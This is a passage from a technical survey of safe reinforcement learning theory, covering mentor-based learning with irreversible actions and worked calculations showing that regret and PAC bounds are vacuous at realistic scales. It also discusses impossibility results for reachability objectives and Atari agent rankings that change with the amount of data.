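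The weights, which come from a standard method called Hedge, keep the number of mistakes low. Because of local generalisation, the check for similar inputs limits the harm from each mistake. For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one dimension and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

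### When some moves are permanent

In this model, a catastrophe is the only lasting effect of an action. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent with a single run and a limited number of questions could also earn high rewards in an MDP where some actions cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, even with infinitely many states.

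Their regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. An agent that takes the wrong door while the mentor takes the right one therefore has regret of about T. The new algorithm works much like the old one. At the first step of the two-door task, it has no record of a similar situation, so it asks the mentor and takes the same door.

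Plaut and colleagues bound the regret by splitting it into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. Suppose an algorithm keeps the sum of risks in the catastrophe model at or below R. The agent never observes the risks, so the same bound covers every risk function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones built from the MDP's own transition probabilities. At any step, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states can then fall short of the mentor's by at most about R. The loss from worse states is therefore up to R per step, or TR over the run, and worse actions add at most another R.

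A subconstant R therefore gives sublinear regret. For n-dimensional states, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That is T^0.75 in one dimension and about T^0.95 in ten, which Plaut and colleagues describe as only barely sublinear.

The guarantee depends on substantial assumptions. The mentor must be available whenever the agent meets an unfamiliar state, and must know the right action before harm is done. The agent must recognise when a state is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem, and must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Regret is measured against the mentor's own performance, so an agent that copies an irreversible mistake by the mentor has no regret.

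Plaut and colleagues note that a 2019 result by Kosoy does better on this last point. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward. That result needs finitely many states and finitely many possible worlds.

### Resets and safe actions

Resets remove the need for a mentor, but they assume that something outside the learner can restore the starting state and that no harm outlasts the episode. The dead state in the combination lock, for example, traps the learner only until the episode ends. These assumptions hold in a simulator but not in a hospital. Majumdar and colleagues' robot can learn from falling down a stairwell only if the fall leaves it undamaged and someone carries it back up.

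Cohen and colleagues compare a partial version of this to parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Plaut and colleagues are less confident about training in a protected setting, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations once it leaves.

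A known safe action is another substitute. Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that methods of this type generally also assume that a single violation can do only limited harm and that the safe policy stays within the safety limit by a known margin. The baseline of Mazumdar and colleagues has such a margin. Under these assumptions, the learner can take a risky action with a small, known probability. If a single mistake can do unlimited harm, no fixed probability of taking that risk is small enough.

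Liaw and Plaut drop both assumptions. At each step, their learner receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or lets an existing policy act. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner is told that acting has a positive reward on the most familiar input, and similar inputs have similar rewards. When the learner abstains, it does not observe the reward that acting would have given.

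Caution is provably necessary. If the inputs are sometimes so unfamiliar that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, there is a reward function for which any learner that always acts at the first step has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms such as UCB1 do act at the first step, because they begin by trying every option once.

Caution isn't always enough either. Suppose every input in a run of 1,000 steps lies at a distance of 1,000. In one world, acting always earns a reward of 1, and in another it always loses 999. A learner that never acts misses a total reward of 1,000 in the first world, while one that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. This is the two-door problem with a huge loss instead of a trap.

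Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its data don't already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the expected regret is sublinear, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The guarantee also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may not be true for a car on a motorway or a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

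## Whether the bounds say anything at realistic sizes

Even a correct regret bound gives no information until it falls below the most that any learner could lose, which is 1 per step when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### UCBVI after a hundred million steps

Take a small task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and a run of T = 10⁸ steps, or ten million episodes. Without constants and logarithms, the three terms of the bound that Azar and colleagues prove for UCBVI with the variance-based bonus are

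√(HSAT) = √(10 × 10 × 4 × 10⁸) = 200,000,

H²S²A = 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000,

H√T = 10 × 10,000 = 100,000.

They add up to 340,000, about 0.3% of the at most 100 million that a learner could lose. The run is also 25 times as long as the burn-in of H³S³A = 4 million steps, so the bound looks very good.

The full theorem has the constants 30, 2500 and 4, and the logarithm L = ln(5HSAT/δ). With δ = 0.1, L = ln(2 × 10¹²) ≈ 28.3 and L² ≈ 802.

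| Term | Without constants and logarithms | In the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Leading term | 200,000 | 170 million |
| Middle term | 40,000 | 80 billion |
| Last term | 100,000 | 2.1 million |
| Most that any learner can lose | 100 million | 100 million |

The full bound is about 800 times the largest possible loss. It allows an average loss of 8,000 per episode, although the total reward in an episode is at most 10. Nearly all of this comes from the middle term, which includes a factor of 2500L², or two million. The bound drops below T only after about 134 billion steps, which would take more than four years in a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second.

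The regret bound for the simpler bonus grows faster but has smaller constants. At 10⁸ steps it is about 8.4 billion, which is a tenth of the bound for the variance-based bonus but still 84 times the largest possible loss. The variance-based bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 30 trillion steps, so choosing an algorithm by its growth rate would mean relying on an advantage that no real run would reach.

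The constants affect the algorithm as well as the proof. If a learner with the simpler bonus spreads its 10⁸ steps evenly over the 40 state-action pairs, each pair still has a bonus of about 1.15 at the end. Over ten steps these bonuses add up to more than 10, so at the start of an episode every action still has the maximum score.

### Half a billion episodes for sixteen cells

The reach-avoid bound of Majumdar and colleagues is loose too. Their main test had 17 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1. Suppose the longest deadline α is 30 steps. The first term of the bound is then

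8 × 17 × √(8 × 4 × 30 × K × ln(2 × 4 × 30 × K/0.1)) = 136 √(960 K ln(2400K)).

Each episode can add at most 1 to the regret, so the bound is informative only when it is below K. The first term is below K only when K exceeds 136² × 960 × ln(2400K), or about 17.8 million times the logarithm. This happens at about 500 million episodes, where the logarithm is about 27.8. The other terms add only about 1%.

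A shorter deadline doesn't help much. The farthest open cells in this grid are six moves apart, and each move works 90% of the time, so a 13-step deadline would be long enough even in episode 200 million. But with α = 13, the first term still exceeds K until about that episode.

In the experiment, average regret fell within the first few episodes, though the learner already knew the transition graph. With a deadline of 30, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 only after about 59 billion episodes.

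The calculation is also generous, because it assumes a deadline that the theorem doesn't supply in advance. Someone planning a run has only the limit

α ≤ 3Λ ln(2√K), rounded up, where Λ = S ln(δ/6) / ln(1 − p_min^S).

The paper's comparison of theoretical guarantees uses p_min = 0.01. With 17 states, p_min^S is 10⁻³⁴, and Λ is about 17 × 4.09 × 10³⁴, or 7 × 10³⁵ steps. A computer that had run a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. Moves in the grid fail with probability 0.1, so a designer who knew this could use p_min = 0.1, but Λ would still be about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps.

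Λ is so large because the proof allows for the worst possible layout, in which the learner must pass through all 17 states in a row, each time by a transition of probability p_min, and start again whenever a transition fails. In the actual grid, a robot needs about seven steps on average to cross the grid.

The bound for learning the transition graph is even larger. Majumdar and colleagues call their method polynomial, but its sample bound grows as 1/p_min^(4S). With S = 17 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01, the formula gives about 10¹⁴⁶ steps.

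### What a designer can still use

Nobody could use these numbers to set a budget or decide when to stop, but the theorems still rule out some failures, such as taking exponentially long to solve the combination lock, as random button-pressing does.

The growth rates also show which design choices are likely to increase regret. For example, adding ten yes-or-no facts to the description of each state multiplies the number of states by 1,024. The leading term of UCBVI's bound becomes 32 times as large, and its middle term about a million times as large. Designers should therefore leave out facts that don't matter to the task. The bound doesn't prove that including them would increase regret, however, because an upper bound may grow faster than the actual regret.

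The UCBVI bound also shows what the user has to know: the set of states and actions, the length of an episode, the range of the rewards, the planned number of steps and the failure probability. A poor guess at the number of steps matters little, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Planning for 10¹² steps instead of 10⁸ raises L from 28.3 to 37.5. But the deadline limit contains p_min raised to the power S, so with 17 states, a guess for p_min that is ten times too low makes the limit 10¹⁷ times as large.

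### Why reachability needs an extra fact

Yang, Littman and Carbin show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no better proof can remove p_min. Their argument uses a machine with two buttons. Each press usually does nothing, but the first button has probability p of taking the machine to the goal, and the second has the same probability of taking it to a trap. A second machine has the buttons swapped. On either machine, someone who knew the right button could reach the goal with probability 1 by pressing it repeatedly.

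A learner that tries the buttons N times sees nothing happen with probability (1 − p)^N. It then has no information about which machine it has. Any policy's success probabilities on the two machines add up to 1, so it can't be close to optimal on both. On at least one machine, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, that is 161 trials if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

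The same construction works for every temporal-logic goal that can remain undecided after any fixed number of steps. If the goal is "never enter the stairwell", a robot that has circled safely so far could still enter it later. One can therefore build a loop with two actions, one with a tiny chance of leading to the stairs.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make very rare events unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p equal to one in a million, reaching the goal is worth about 0.0001 even to someone who knows the right button, so a wrong guess loses at most that much. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is always nearly optimal in the true one. Discounted reward is robust, but safety, reachability and long-run average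 reward are not.

Their impossibility proof covers PAC bounds that count bad policies. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to use at most 1,000 bad policies on every safety task with a certain number of states and actions. In one such task, a robot can stay in its room or move permanently to another. One room is perfectly safe, and in the other a fatal accident happens with probability 0.00005 per step. The task has two versions, which differ in which room is safe. Over 2,001 steps, there is at least a 90% chance that no accident happens, and until one does, both rooms look safe. Every policy is bad in at least one version, so at least 1,001 of the first 2,001 policies are bad in one of them, and the guarantee can't hold in both. A guarantee of at most a million bad policies would fail in the same way if the accident were rarer.

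Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button machines, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each setting, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. An ordinary user doesn't know p, so they can't tell how many samples they need.

### Facts that restore a guarantee

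A lower bound on p_min makes PAC learning possible again. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, and pressing a button can have some effect, the chance that 299 trials all miss that effect is below 5%. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, used this to build what they describe as the first practical algorithm for reachability in MDPs. They report that earlier PAC methods needed longer than the age of the universe even for a handful of states, while theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. The user can stop it at any time and get the best error margin reached so far, which may be as large as 1.

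Knowing p_min also helps with checking a finished policy. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that samples alone can't in general certify that the goal is reachable with probability 1. If p_min is known, a learner can use the expected number of steps to the goal to produce a certificate that others can check.

Alur and colleagues note that researchers have also obtained PAC results by assuming that the transition graph is known. The graph solves the two-button problem at once, because it shows which button can lead to the goal. But suppose both buttons can lead to both places, and when a press has an effect, one button leads to the goal 90% of the time and the other 10%. The graph is then the same whichever button is better, so the learner again has to wait for a rare event. Yang and colleagues say this guarantee also depends on how long the MDP takes to settle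 into a steady state.

A bound on the expected conditional distance also works. This distance is the expected number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it. Suppose it is at most 20 for an optimal policy. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of that policy's successful runs take more than 400 steps, so the learner can aim to reach the goal within 400 steps and lose at most 0.05 in success probability. Goals with a fixed time limit like this are PAC-learnable. On the two-button machine, the distance is 1/p, so bounding it also rules out very rare transitions. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the same quantity for turn-based games.

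Many practical methods replace the temporal-logic goal with a reward that matches it only as some setting approaches a limit. In one method that Alur and colleagues describe, each visit to an approved state ends the run as a success with probability 1 − λ. Suppose a robot should keep returning to its charger forever, but a policy sends it down the stairs after 100 visits. With λ = 0.99, that policy counts as a success 63% of the time, and with λ = 0.9999 only 1% of the time. To catch a policy that fails after a million visits, λ would have to be still closer to 1. The right value depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues say that users just pick a large default. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats such rewards as proxies for the original goal, because the limit is never reached.

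### Who could supply the number

Someone who writes a simulator can often read p_min off the code, and someone who designs a dice game can work it out. But they may also know all the transition probabilities, in which case they could compute a good policy without learning.

For a physical system, p_min must account for every transition, including the rarest failure. An engineer might know that a brake fails about once in a billion uses, but p_min would then be at most 10⁻⁹, making a bound that contains p_min^S useless in practice. Past data can't establish p_min. Palasamudram and colleagues call such parameters "typically unknown", so their algorithm keeps lowering its estimate.

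The user gets no warning if the guess is too high. If the user claims that p_min is 0.01 but a dangerous transition has probability 0.001, 299 trials miss it 74% of the time, and the algorithm then treats it as impossible. A limit on the expected distance seems easier to supply. A warehouse manager may know roughly how long a successful trip to the loading bay should take without knowing the odds of every slip on the way. But the limit is still an assumption about the unknown task, and a learner that has never found a slow, reliable route can't confirm it.

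Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms for temporal-logic goals still work well in practice, even with continuous states. They suggest that realistic tasks have extra structure that makes learning possible, and that theorists need measures that reflect this structure.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Few bounds cover agents that use neural networks, so researchers compare these agents by experiment. Performance after long training can also be a poor predictor of performance with little data. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared seven such agents on Atari games, both after 100,000 interactions with each game and in training runs of up to 200 million frames. On the scoring scale, random play is 0 and a human player is 1.

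Three of the agents (C51, QRDQN and IQN) learn the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. Such agents had performed best in comparisons with long training, so researchers working with little data used them as baselines. These researchers often left out the dueling agent, a simpler design from 2016 that separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds.

| Agent, after 100,000 interactions | Median score | Mean score | 20th percentile |
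|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double-Q | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling agent's median is more than twice that of any other agent in the table and more than four times that of IQN. This affects how to interpret later work such as DrQ, which adds data augmentation to the dueling agent. The paper that introduced DrQ reported an 82% gain over a distributional competitor, but Korkmaz finds a gain of only 11% over the dueling agent itself, and a later reimplementation of DrQ scores below the dueling agent.

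The evidence is less clear than Korkmaz suggests. By mean score, the dueling agent is third, behind Double-Q and C51. In the short runs, Korkmaz gave the baseline agents the settings from the DrQ paper, which may favour the dueling agent because DrQ is built on that agent. The results show that an agent that leads after long training need not lead in short runs, but they don't establish one correct ranking for small amounts of data.

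Korkmaz also uses a regret bound to explain how such a reversal can happen. When a learner estimates values from d features, the best possible regret on the hardest tasks grows roughly like

d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures how badly the features fit the task. More features take longer to learn but usually fit better. Suppose a large model has d = 100 and I = 0.0001, and a small one has d = 25 and I = 0.002. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the horizon, the formula gives about 32,000 for the large model after 100,000 episodes and 8,900 for the small one. After a billion episodes, it gives 4.2 million and 10.8 million. The order changes at about 69 million episodes.

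The formula describes the hardest task in each of two classes, with different rewards, so it doesn't prove that the ranking of two agents will reverse on the same Atari game. It also applies only from about d² episodes onwards (10,000 for the larger model), so it doesn't cover the start of learning.
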